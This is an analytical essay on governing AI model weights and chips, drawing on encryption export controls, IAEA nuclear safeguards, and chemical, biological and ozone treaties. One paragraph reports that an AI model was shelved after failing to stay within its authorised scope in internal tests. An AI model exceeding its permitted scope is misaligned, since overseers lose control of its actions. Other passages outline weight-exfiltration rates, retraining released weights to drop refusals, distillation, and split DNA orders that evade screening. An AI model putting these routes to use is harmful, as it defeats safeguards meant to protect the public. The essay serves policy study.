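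In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for strong encryption. Copies soon appeared abroad. Federal authorities investigated Zimmermann for about three years and closed the case in January 1996 without charges. A conviction might have deterred other programmers, but it would not have recovered the copies already abroad. US export rules did not restrict printed books, so PGP's supporters published the source code on paper, and volunteers abroad scanned the pages and rebuilt the software.

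Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged the licence itself. In 1995 he sued the government for requiring permission to publish an encryption program he had written. A federal judge ruled the next year that source code is speech protected by the US Constitution. In May 1999, an appeals panel agreed in *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice* that the licensing scheme was an unlawful restraint on speech before publication. The full court then withdrew that decision to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. The litigation therefore put pressure on the government but set no binding national precedent.

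The government relaxed its controls on encryption exports in stages. In November 1996, an order by President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department, which began to allow exports with 56-bit keys if companies promised to build in a way for the authorities to recover keys. BIS still listed the 1996 order among the legal authorities for its 2025 rule on weights. In 1998, campaigners built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days, so even products at the new limit gave customers little security. In January 2000, the government allowed exports of most retail encryption products of any strength after a single review, and let programmers post source code publicly if they notified the government. By then foreign companies were selling strong encryption too, and online shops and banks needed it, so the courts were only one of several reasons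 for the change.

Like encryption software, weights spread easily, and requiring a licence to publish them in the United States would probably lead to similar lawsuits. It may be harder to persuade a court that weights are speech, because programmers read and discuss source code, but nobody reads a model's numerical weights to learn what its developer thinks. A court could still see publishing weights as a way of sharing scientific results.

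Model weights differ from PGP in two important ways. PGP ran on an ordinary home computer, but the 16 H100s needed for a large model cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments can therefore limit large-scale use of a leaked model by controlling chips, at least until smaller models with the same abilities run on cheaper hardware. An AI developer can also serve millions of customers without giving any of them the weights, whereas PGP's makers had to distribute the program because two people who wanted to exchange secret messages each needed a copy.

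### Guarding the file

While the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, control depends on preventing theft. The 2025 rule set security conditions for authorised data centres and for some weights stored outside allied countries. It required vetted staff, a programme to detect disloyal insiders, windowless server rooms, and constant patrols or an alarm system with a 15-minute response. Outside assessors had to certify each year that the data centre met the main security standard.

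The most unusual condition concerned the speed at which data could leave. The operator had to work out how much output each connection to the weights needed for its legitimate purpose, and then limit it to that rate. If someone could extract the whole model through a connection in six months or less, the operator could offer access only through a narrow interface, for example one that answered questions. For a one-terabyte model, the dividing line is:

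10^12 bytes / 15.8 million seconds ≈ 63,000 bytes per second

That is slow for a computer network but not for text. A service that sends 200 characters a second to each of 1,000 users is sending three times the limit. A busy commercial service therefore cannot rely on the speed limit alone and also has to make sure that its output never contains pieces of the file. If a thief could compress the weights to a tenth of their size without spoiling the model, a six-month theft would take 18 days.

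Such limits mainly slow down an attacker who works through the network. They do less against an employee with a drive and physical access, so the rule also covered staff and buildings. None of these measures protects against the developer itself, or against a government that orders the developer to hand over the weights.

### Hosted access as a licence

When customers send requests to a model on the developer's own servers, the developer can act much like a licensing office. It can check who each customer is, limit what they may do, keep records and withdraw access within seconds. Anthropic, for example, announced in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) that it would refuse companies more than half owned by firms from countries it does not serve, including China.

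Hosted access also makes it easier to tell a forbidden use from a permitted one, because the host can read the request, while an inspector outside a data centre sees only a building and a power line. Mistakes are still common when harmful requests are rare. If 100 of 100 million daily requests are dangerous, and a filter wrongly blocks one harmless request in 1,000, it will block about 100,000 harmless requests a day. But a blocked request usually annoys the customer only briefly, whereas a false alarm at a data centre may require a visit by inspectors, so a host can use a much stricter test.

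In 2026, OpenAI used hosted access to control which of a model's abilities different customers could use. It had classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model with "critical" abilities in cyberattacks, and in September it first offered the model to a limited set of organisations, then opened it to paying subscribers. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and OpenAI said only a small group of testers would get the full abilities, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Later that month, OpenAI shelved the public release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

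Because OpenAI still held the weights, it could make both decisions and reverse them if they proved too strict or too lenient. A developer that releases the weights themselves in stages can widen access but not withdraw it. In 2019, OpenAI published GPT-2 in increasingly large versions over nine months while it watched for misuse, but it could not have recalled any version if it had found some.

These are private decisions by a company that sells access, and US export law has mostly not restricted them. The 2025 rule expressly allowed authorised data centres to offer models through an interface, and would have restricted this only if the United States imposed the same limits at home. The November 2026 rule on rentals goes a little further, because a data centre's capacity can count towards the threshold if its customer uses it to provide models to a Chinese company.

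A government that wanted a real licence could require hosts to verify customers and keep logs, and could reserve the most dangerous abilities for approved organisations. Customers might still use false identities or intermediaries, as some Chinese users have reportedly done to rent chips. Sastry and colleagues list large-scale use of models, as well as training, among the activities that need thousands of chips, so the biggest hosts would be fairly easy to supervise. A host that served a leaked model to a few dozen customers would be much harder to find.

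### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can learn from a hosted model without access to its weights by using distillation, which means collecting many of the model's answers and training another model to imitate them. The second model is usually less capable than the first, but it may gain some of the first model's most useful skills at a far lower cost.

Security designed to protect the weight file does little to stop someone from collecting the model's answers. A million answers of 4,000 characters each amount to about 4 gigabytes. If outgoing data were limited so that copying a one-terabyte file took six months, those answers could still be sent out in less than 18 hours.

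The host has to look for suspicious customers instead. It can limit each account's usage, look for groups of accounts with similar questions or payment details, and hide the model's intermediate reasoning, which is especially useful for training. Each of these measures inconveniences some honest customers, such as companies that process thousands of documents a day. A patient imitator can spread its questions over many accounts and several hosts.

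Distillation therefore weakens the control that hosted access provides, but less than theft does. The imitator still needs chips and skilled staff for its own training run, which inspectors might detect and which may need a licence. Rules that count only training operations could understate how much the new model benefits from the original run, because training on the old model's answers transfers some of that benefit without repeating all the operations.

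### How far behind are open-weight models?

A government's time to prepare for a dangerous ability runs from the first closed model that has it to the first open-weight model that matches it. The government could use that time to repair vulnerable software, tighten controls on the sale of materials for biological weapons, or decide whether publishing model weights should require permission.

Epoch AI's *How Far Behind Are Open Models?* (2024) estimated this lag at about one year. A year later, Epoch AI used an index that combines many tests and found that open-weight models trailed by about three months on average. Because the methods differ, the two figures do not prove that the lag fell by three-quarters.

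In late September 2026, Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 5.5 led another index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, with 58 points. Xiaomi said its open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46.3, ahead of two other Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.3 at 45 and Kimi K3 at 44, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026). The gap of about 12 points between Claude Opus 5.5 and MiMo-V2.6-Pro is large, but nobody can convert it directly into a lag in months.

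All these comparisons have weaknesses. Developers can tune a model to do well on familiar tests, which makes it look closer to the leaders than it is in ordinary work. The comparisons also measure the lag from a closed model's public release, so the real lag is longer if the developer had already used the model internally for several months. The lag can also vary by ability. An open-weight model could be a year behind on average and still match the best closed models at finding flaws in software.

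### Whether to publish

Supporters of open release argue that published weights let outside researchers examine a model closely and improve it. Hospitals and companies can run it on their own machines without sending private data to a host, and users keep access if a foreign government or a single company changes its policy. Supporters also object that hosted access lets a few companies decide who may use an important technology.

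The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration examined these arguments in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). It advised the government not to restrict open weights at that time, but to collect evidence on their risks and prepare to act if the evidence changed. It judged open weights by the risk they add compared with closed models and other existing technology. Withholding a model achieves little if a search engine or a textbook already gives the same help.

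The argument for restricting the release of weights is that little can be done afterwards. A person who downloads the weights can train the model to stop refusing harmful requests, and can use it without a host recording what they do. If researchers discover a dangerous ability six months later, the publisher can remove the file from its website but not from other people's computers. Barnett adds that without better reporting by developers, someone could train and release a dangerous model before officials knew it existed.

 

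The evidence favours restricting the weights of a model with a proven and serious ability to cause harm, because withheld weights can still be published later but publication cannot be undone. Publishing most other models has real benefits and adds little risk. It is difficult to tell the two groups apart before release, and doing so requires testers to try to remove the model's safeguards as a hostile user would.

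A requirement to get a licence before publishing model weights would be unusually easy to enforce against a known company. Publishers want people to download their models, so officials would learn of a violation almost at once. That would be too late to undo the harm, but a heavy and nearly certain penalty could deter the company from publishing without a licence. It would not deter someone who leaked the weights anonymously.

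An American licence would not bind Xiaomi or the makers of GLM and Kimi either. If only the United States required permission to publish weights, users could still download the leading Chinese models, and American developers would lose some users to them. The restriction would then protect only against abilities that no foreign open-weight model had yet matched, and only until one caught up. To extend that protection, the United States would need China to restrict publication too.

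## Comparison with nuclear material

An American rule against publishing model weights would last only if China agreed to it. Governments that distrusted each other have reached lasting agreements on nuclear material, and many proposals for controlling AI chips borrow from those agreements. The most direct is *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which proposes to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium".

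A nuclear bomb needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. According to Baker, obtaining one of these materials is the hardest step in making a bomb, so governments concentrate their controls on that step. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction. Most nuclear power stations use fuel enriched to less than 5%, while bombs usually need about 90%, and the same centrifuges can produce both. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and a reprocessing plant can separate it from the spent fuel.

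### Two kinds of licence and a missing ban

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons may enrich uranium and run reactors as long as the IAEA can inspect their nuclear material. These inspections, known as safeguards, work like the conditions of a licence. The treaty does not require them in the five countries it recognises as nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China). Those countries let the IAEA inspect selected facilities and may withdraw material from inspection, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and the IAEA inspects only particular facilities and materials there.

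Countries also license nuclear exports. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 member governments. Members keep common lists of sensitive goods, and each licenses its own exports. In 1992 the group added a list of dual-use goods, such as special steels and precision machine tools, and began to require that buyers of nuclear equipment accept inspection of all their nuclear material. The group's guidelines are not legally binding, and its members exempted India from the inspection requirement in 2008.

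Governments have never agreed on a production limit. In 1993 the UN General Assembly called for a treaty to ban the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva was supposed to negotiate it, but the conference works by consensus, and Pakistan has blocked the talks since 2009. Pakistan argues that a ban on new production would lock in India's larger stock of material. Any country with fewer AI chips than its rival would object to a cap on new chips for the same reason.

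Verification was also in dispute. In 2004 the US government said nobody could realistically verify such a ban, a position it reversed five years later. Inspectors would have to enter plants that had served weapons programmes and tell new material from old. Some navies use highly enriched uranium as submarine fuel. If the treaty allowed this, inspectors who found new material would still have to establish what it was for.

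### What inspectors have to catch, and how soon

The IAEA defines successful inspection in terms of an amount and a deadline. The amount is the "significant quantity", which the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines as roughly the amount of material with which someone might be able to make a bomb, after allowing for losses in manufacture. The deadline depends on how long it would take to turn the material into metal bomb parts:

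| Material | Significant quantity | Time needed to make bomb parts |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7 to 10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1 to 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months |

These times assume that the country has already built the necessary plants, practised with substitute materials and made the rest of the bomb. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, inspectors should notice a diversion in about the time such a country needs to make the parts. In practice, they can take longer. The shortest typical interval between inspections that Baker gives is a month, about three times as long as a country would need to convert metal into parts.

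The amounts are also open to dispute. Moore (2025) warns in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that people often mistake them for the minimum needed for a bomb. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg of plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. If the IAEA did the same, its inspectors would have to visit about twice as often, and Moore considers the agency chronically underfunded. The IAEA spent about $150 million on verification in 2022, according to Baker. The definition of a dangerous amount therefore depends partly on how much inspection governments will pay for.

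### Material that refuses to add up

Inspectors check nuclear material with the same kind of account described for chip factories, and call the unexplained remainder "material unaccounted for". The remainder should be zero for whole objects, such as fuel assemblies, but the IAEA expects some remainder for powders, liquids and gases, because every measurement has an error and some material sticks to pipes and tanks.

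According to the glossary, a well-run plant should achieve an error of 0.2% for uranium enrichment and 1% for plutonium reprocessing. At a large reprocessing plant that separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, an error of 1% is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. For inspectors to have a 95% chance of noticing a diversion, with a 5% chance of accusing an honest operator, about 260 kg would have to be missing.

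More frequent accounts make a sudden theft easier to detect. With a monthly account, the error would shrink to roughly 7 kg, slightly less than one significant quantity. But a state that removed 1 kg a month would stay well within the error and have enough for a bomb in eight months. Inspectors therefore also add up the differences over many periods to look for a steady loss.

Because the account is imprecise, the IAEA also uses seals and cameras. If an inspector seals a container and later finds the seal intact, the earlier measurement still holds. A camera can show that nobody has entered a store since the last visit. According to Baker, the agency aims for a 90 to 95% chance of detecting a diversion of the most sensitive material.

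Environmental samples can reveal activities that the records omit. An inspector wipes a cloth over a surface, and a laboratory looks for particles of uranium or plutonium. The particles can show that someone has processed nuclear material in a building that was supposed to have none, even after the equipment is gone.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and IAEA inspectors regularly checked the material it declared. Some of its secret weapons work took place in buildings next to the ones they visited. To enrich uranium, Iraq relied heavily on large electromagnets, a method the United States had used for the Hiroshima bomb and later abandoned, so controls on centrifuge parts did little to stop it. Inspectors learned how far the programme had got only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991.

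The inspectors had largely done what their agreements required. Baker lists several explanations for why the governments that designed the system in the early 1970s left this gap. They expected intelligence agencies to find secret plants, and thought few countries could build a complete set of them. They also considered giving inspectors wide access politically unacceptable and knew of no good way to search a whole country.

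Iran, Libya and Syria later exploited the same gap by building secret facilities while under the standard inspections. Baker found no case of a state diverting a significant quantity from an inspected facility. That record suggests that the inspections deter cheating at declared sites, but that a determined government builds secret ones instead.

In 1997 the IAEA adopted a model for an Additional Protocol, an agreement that countries can sign on top of their existing one. It changed the system in several ways:

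- Countries must declare more, including uranium mines, factories that make centrifuges, research that uses no nuclear material, and the other buildings on a nuclear site.
- Inspectors may visit these places at 24 hours' notice, and in some cases at two hours' notice.
- Inspectors may ask to take environmental samples almost anywhere in the country. A government that cannot grant access must try to satisfy them in another way, for example at a neighbouring location.

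Countries also benefit, because the IAEA can relax its inspections of a country's declared sites if it concludes that the country has no undeclared material or activities. According to the IAEA's figures for 2024, 137 of the 182 countries with comprehensive inspection agreements also had a protocol in force, and the agency reached this conclusion for 75 of them. An EU statement to the agency's board in 2026 also gives the figure as 75, with 63 evaluations still under way. Even with wider access, the IAEA can take years to rule out secret work.

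The protocol has had only one serious test. While Iran was applying it, the IAEA took samples at three suspected sites and found particles of processed uranium at all of them. Iran struggled to explain the particles, and it later stopped applying the protocol. Governments had tipped off the agency about at least some of these sites. Baker considers such tips irreplaceable, because the IAEA has no reliable process of its own for finding secret plants.

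Detection also did not resolve the problem in Iran, where inspectors lost access to the country's enriched uranium after military attacks on its nuclear facilities in June 2025. In November the IAEA (2025) reported that inspectors had returned to many undamaged facilities, but that the status of the uranium needed "urgently to be addressed".

### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, showed how a buyer could get around export licences. In the early 1970s he worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of the enrichment company Urenco, where he could see centrifuge designs and learn who supplied the parts. He used this knowledge to help build Pakistan's enrichment programme. From the late 1980s, he and his associates sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

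The network split the work so that few suppliers saw the whole order. Workshops in several countries made parts, and companies in Dubai forwarded them under false descriptions. A Malaysian factory made thousands of centrifuge components for Libya. Its owner said it had believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry. Malaysia did not belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, so the group's rules did not apply to the factory's exports.

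Intelligence agencies eventually penetrated the network, partly through an informant inside it. In October 2003 the authorities intercepted a ship carrying the Malaysian parts and diverted it to Italy. Libya gave up its weapons programme two months later, and Khan confessed on Pakistani television in early 2004. By then the network had operated for more than 15 years, and Iran and North Korea already had the technology.

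Chip smugglers use methods similar to those of Khan's network, including front companies, false labels and shipments through third countries. But Khan's network could order new centrifuge parts from ordinary engineering workshops, whereas chip smugglers can only redirect chips made in a few advanced factories. If those factories record every chip, investigators have a starting point that they lacked in Khan's case.

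### Chips compared with uranium

| | Nuclear material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Physical signature | Radiation and lasting traces | Heat and power use, only while running |
| Number of suppliers | 6 to 59 makers of each dual-use item | 1 to 3 companies at many steps |
| Lifetime | Thousands of years or more | Several years |
| Civil demand | Hundreds of power reactors, mostly using low-enriched fuel | Millions of chips a year, suitable for lawful and forbidden work alike |
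| Quantity that matters | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | From 100,000 chips down to 16, depending on the rule |
| Copies of the end product | Impossible | Unlimited copies of model weights |

The supplier figures come from Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), which argues that chips should be easier to control than nuclear goods because so few companies can make them. The comparison is somewhat uneven, since it sets typical nuclear goods against the most concentrated steps in chip production. It could also become outdated, because China is building its own supply chain.

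Chips are much easier to count than plutonium in solution. A finished chip is a discrete item, like a fuel assembly, so the account for a warehouse of chips should balance exactly. A cluster of 10,000 chips would be about 0.17% of the 5.9 million that Nvidia is expected to make in 2026, and a significant quantity of plutonium is 0.1% of the yearly output of the reprocessing plant in the example. The shares are similar, but only the plutonium inspectors face a 1% measurement error.

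It is much harder to establish what a chip has been used for. An inspector can infer a good deal about what uranium could be used for from its enrichment level, and the IAEA sets a threshold at 20%. No measurement of a chip offers a similar clue. Computing also leaves no residue like uranium dust, and Baker sees no obvious equivalent of environmental sampling for AI. If an owner removes the chips from a building and destroys the logs, an inspector who arrives a month later may find only an empty room with a large power connection.

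Hendrycks and his co-authors write that satellites can easily detect undeclared data centres, but this holds mainly for large sites that nobody tries to hide. Centrifuge plants are a discouraging precedent, because they use little electricity and the IAEA failed to notice several of them.

The short life of chips appears to make them easier to control than nuclear material. Half of any stock of plutonium-239 takes about 24,000 years to decay, so a ban on new production would leave old stocks usable indefinitely. If owners retire a tenth of their chips each year, half of the existing chips are gone in less than seven years. Belfield adds that a country cannot stockpile chips for long, because new generations soon make them uncompetitive. This gives suppliers leverage over a country that wants to stay at the frontier.

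A shrinking stock of chips gives regulators less leverage over someone who wants to reach a fixed, dangerous ability if training methods keep improving. Suppose that training methods become three times as efficient each year, the slowest estimate Barnett cites. A stock that shrank by a tenth over a year could still do 2.7 times as much useful training as the year before. The significant quantities for uranium and plutonium, by contrast, are the same today as in the IAEA's first glossary of 1980. An agency that counted chips would have to keep lowering the amount it considered significant.

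### When the product can be copied

Unlike nuclear material, model weights can be copied. A thief who takes 25 kg of uranium-235 can make only a limited number of bombs from it. Belfield accepts that the trained model may be intangible, but replies that training is not, because it needs expensive equipment and a lot of energy. He would therefore regulate training as governments regulate enrichment. This would do little once the weights have leaked.

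Khan's centrifuge drawings are the closest nuclear parallel to stolen model weights, because anyone could copy them and no inspector could recover them. But Libya began buying from Khan's network in the 1990s and still had no working enrichment plant in 2003, because the drawings were useless without thousands of precise parts, uranium and skilled engineers. A recipient of stolen weights, by contrast, needs only a small cluster of chips to run them.

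### How far the analogy goes

Hendrycks and his co-authors propose chip controls to keep advanced AI from terrorists and small hostile states, and the nuclear analogy works best for this aim. Such groups cannot build a chip factory. Export licences, registers and inspections have made it slower and more expensive for similar groups to obtain nuclear material. Governments may also be able to build location checks and operating licences into chips, which they cannot do with uranium.

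The comparison with nuclear material is much weaker for restraining the leading powers. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep their nuclear weapons and requires its other members to accept inspection. An AI agreement on the same pattern would require inspections everywhere except in the United States and China, which have the most advanced developers. Belfield thinks an international AI agency would more likely consist of American allies, without China. To restrain the great powers, Hendrycks and his co-authors rely on the threat that each side could sabotage the other's projects. The nuclear measure closest to a worldwide cap on training is the proposed ban on producing material for weapons, which governments have failed to agree on for more than 30 years.

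American and Soviet inspectors eventually counted missiles at each other's bases, so rival powers can accept intrusive checks. Baker, who did most of his research as a contractor for OpenAI, concludes that the problems of verifying limits on large-scale training could be reduced to ones that nuclear inspectors have managed. He says this depends on tests that protect companies' secrets at an acceptable cost, and on governments setting up a modest inspection system early that they can strengthen later. He acknowledges that governments negotiated nuclear controls after seeing what the bomb could do, while some of the dangers of AI are still speculative.

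The IAEA is a precedent for starting small, since its first inspections covered only research reactors. However, its inspectors lacked the power to search for undeclared sites, and adding that power later was slow. The Additional Protocol supplied much of it, but each country had to accept the protocol separately, and 27 years later 45 of the 182 countries with comprehensive agreements still had no protocol in force. An agreement on AI chips would avoid that delay if it let inspectors visit undeclared sites from the beginning.

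## Comparison with chemicals, pathogens and ozone-depleting gases

Rival states have accepted inspectors at nuclear plants but have never agreed on inspections for many other technologies. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe compared arms control efforts across 24 technologies, from early firearms to cyber weapons, to find a general explanation for this difference. Almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, and they argue that the prospects for an agreement depend on two features of this overlap.

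One feature is distinguishability, which Vaynman and Volpe judge by whether military and civilian versions look different, come from different production processes and appear in different places, and by how quickly someone could convert one into the other. The other is integration, meaning how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. An inspector at a nuclear reactor learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft, while one at a shipyard may see many kinds of vessel that the agreement does not cover.

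If a technology is hard to distinguish, inspectors have to look closely. If it is also highly integrated, a close look exposes many other secrets. Together, the two features give four predictions:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Best prospects (long-range missiles since 1970) | Agreements that rely on spying or limited inspections (warships, aircraft) |
| Hard to distinguish | Agreements with intrusive inspections (nuclear material) | "Dead zone" with almost no agreements (cyber weapons, modern drones) |

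Technologies can move between these groups. When the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on missiles in 1964, Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. The Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s, missiles sat in underground silos, while space rockets had become larger and still flew from open launch pads. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

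Space weapons, by contrast, became harder to identify. In 1967 the superpowers banned nuclear weapons in orbit without inspections, because American officials thought they could recognise an armed satellite. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

### How strong the pattern is

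Vaynman and Volpe divide the history of the 24 technologies into 29 episodes. They find strong support for their theory in 23 episodes, moderate support in one and neutral evidence in five. Five episodes fall in the dead zone, and among these, states reached an agreement only on biological weapons.

These results are less decisive than they look because Vaynman and Volpe scored the technologies themselves, reduced each feature to "high" or "low", and then judged whether the outcome fitted. Their predictions for the two middle groups also allow for both success and failure, so the failed missile freeze and the successful chemical weapons treaty both count as strong support.

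Chemicals and modern biotechnology have the same scores. Military uses of both are hard to distinguish from civilian ones, and both are rare in military units but common in the civilian economy. Yet the theory places chemicals among the technologies that inspectors can manage and biotechnology in the dead zone. Vaynman and Volpe explain the difference by whether military or commercial secrecy mattered more in each negotiation. This explanation is plausible, but it comes from studying the same negotiations whose outcome the theory is meant to explain.

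They also deliberately set politics aside to isolate the effect of technology. According to New Books Network's summary, Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), argues that domestic uncertainty, such as a change of leader, can make an agreement possible.

The data set provides little direct evidence about AI chips because it covers only weapons and the vehicles that carry them. Vaynman and Volpe would score semiconductors and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and highly integrated, which would put them in the dead zone. They left such technologies out because governments have had little reason to limit them, so the lack of agreements is weak evidence that limits would fail.

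### The ban on chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons completely, and only four countries remain outside it. Inspectors cannot enforce the ban by sight, because the nerve agent sarin and the common antifreeze ingredient ethylene glycol are both colourless, odourless liquids. Many chemical plants can also make several products with the same equipment.

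The treaty deals with this by sorting the most worrying chemicals into three lists, called schedules, and applying different rules to each:

| Chemicals | National cap | Plants must declare above (per year) | Routine inspections above (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: nerve agents, mustard gas and their closest ingredients | 1 tonne | 100 g for research laboratories | Any declared site |
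| Schedule 2: chemicals with limited civilian uses | None | 1 kg to 1 tonne | 10 kg to 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3: mass-produced chemicals such as phosgene | None | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

The one-tonne cap limits both how much a country may hold at any time and how much it may acquire in a year, whether by making it, importing it or taking it from old weapons. It therefore limits production, but leaves enough for medical research and for testing gas masks. Members declared more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons and finished destroying them in 2023. The treaty relies on registration and inspection for the other two schedules because industry needs those chemicals. The ban also covers any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, including chlorine, which is on none of the schedules because water companies and factories use so much of it.

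Vaynman and Volpe give several reasons why chemical companies accepted inspections despite worrying about their trade secrets. Many countries already inspected chemical plants for safety, and the technology was old enough that a visitor would learn little of value to a competitor. The industry also helped design "managed access", which lets the owner lock documents in a safe or cover sensitive equipment before inspectors enter.

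If a member suspects an undeclared site, it can demand a challenge inspection at short notice. The treaty's executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. Yet no member requested one in the treaty's first 25 years. A government that does so has to accuse another publicly, may have to reveal how it learned of the site, and looks foolish if inspectors find nothing. Most of the plans for AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include challenge inspections, and governments could be just as reluctant to use them.

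Syria is the treaty's best-known failure. It joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people, and declared 26 sites. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) supervised the destruction of about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals but doubted that the declaration was complete. In 2017 the Syrian air force used sarin again, according to the OPCW's investigators.

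Inspectors had suspected for years that weapons were missing, but they could not search for them properly until President Assad's government fell in December 2024 and its successor let them visit suspected sites. In May 2026 the OPCW reported that inspectors had found dozens of undeclared chemical munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, according to the Associated Press (2026). An official told the United Nations Security Council in March that more than 100 further sites may have been involved in the programme.

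### Why nobody inspects for biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention has banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons since 1975, but it has no inspectors. Its support office has a handful of staff, while the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons employs about 500.

Part of the reason is that a one-tonne limit can constrain a nerve agent program but not a bacterial one, because a government can grow bacteria from a tiny sample. If a bacterium divides every 30 minutes, a single cell can produce about a trillion in 20 hours. A country could therefore keep a few vials and grow a stockpile only when it wanted one. Vaccine research also needs dangerous organisms, and the treaty allows them in types and quantities that have a peaceful purpose, so an inspector who finds anthrax in a laboratory still has to establish what it is for.

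According to Vaynman and Volpe, the negotiators left out inspections partly for political reasons, because the Soviet Union would have considered them too intrusive. The United States had already decided to give up its own biological weapons, saw little military value in them, and assumed that the Soviets had little reason to cheat.

This assumption was badly wrong. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after senior scientists began defecting in 1989.

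Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that inspections would expose biodefence work and trade secrets without reliably detecting violations. Biotechnology companies opposed inspections much more strongly than chemical companies had, because a competitor could profit from a glimpse of their latest research. AI developers are in a similar position, since their most valuable methods may be only months old.

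### Licensing laboratories and DNA orders

Governments regulate dangerous organisms mainly through national laws. In the United States, a laboratory that wants to keep any of several dozen listed pathogens and toxins must register, and the FBI vets everyone with access. Congress first tightened the rules after a man bought plague bacteria by mail in 1995, and again after someone posted letters containing anthrax in 2001 and killed five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an army scientist who died before he could be tried. If so, the killer worked in a laboratory that was allowed to hold anthrax. Vetting is much less effective against such insiders than against strangers trying to obtain a pathogen.

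Laboratory rules also assume that a person has to get a virus from someone who already has it, but companies now make DNA to order. In 2018 Canadian researchers reported rebuilding horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from mail-order DNA that cost about $100,000.

Many of these companies therefore check who their customers are and compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences. The members of their main association, founded in 2009, say they account for about 80% of the world's capacity. The checks have been largely voluntary. In 2024 the US government told federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen, and in 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise the policy.

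Edison, Toner and Esvelt tested the screening in 2024 by ordering disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, 36 of which sent them. A customer can also split a suspicious sequence among several companies so that each sees only a harmless-looking part, much as a customer could rent chips from several cloud companies to stay below a threshold. Suppliers would have to compare orders to notice either. Laboratories can also buy machines that make DNA on site, so refusals by the large suppliers may matter less in future.

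### The gas that reappeared

Governments have had much more success with the gases that damage the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited the production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. Rich countries had to stop making them by 1996 and developing countries by 2010, with a few exceptions. A 1997 amendment also required members to license imports and exports.

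Limiting CFCs was easier than limiting AI chips would be, for several reasons. A few companies dominated production, and DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. These companies could sell substitutes, so a ban did not destroy their business. AI developers have no comparable substitute for advanced chips. A special fund also helped poorer countries convert their factories, and treaty members restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

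The ban still created a black market. In the mid-1990s, American officials in Miami described CFCs as the most valuable contraband after cocaine. Customs officers could not easily tell new CFCs from recycled ones, which were still legal to import.

Air measurements revealed the most serious known violation. Members had reported almost no production of CFC-11 since 2006, so its concentration should have kept falling steadily. In a 2018 paper in *Nature*, Montzka and colleagues showed that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown, which pointed to a new source in the north. The researchers estimated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%.

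Old foam in buildings and refrigerators made this harder to establish, because it was still releasing tens of thousands of tonnes of CFC-11 a year. Changes in atmospheric circulation could also have explained up to half of the apparent increase. But samples taken in Hawaii contained CFC-11 along with other industrial pollutants, which suggested that someone in eastern Asia was releasing it.

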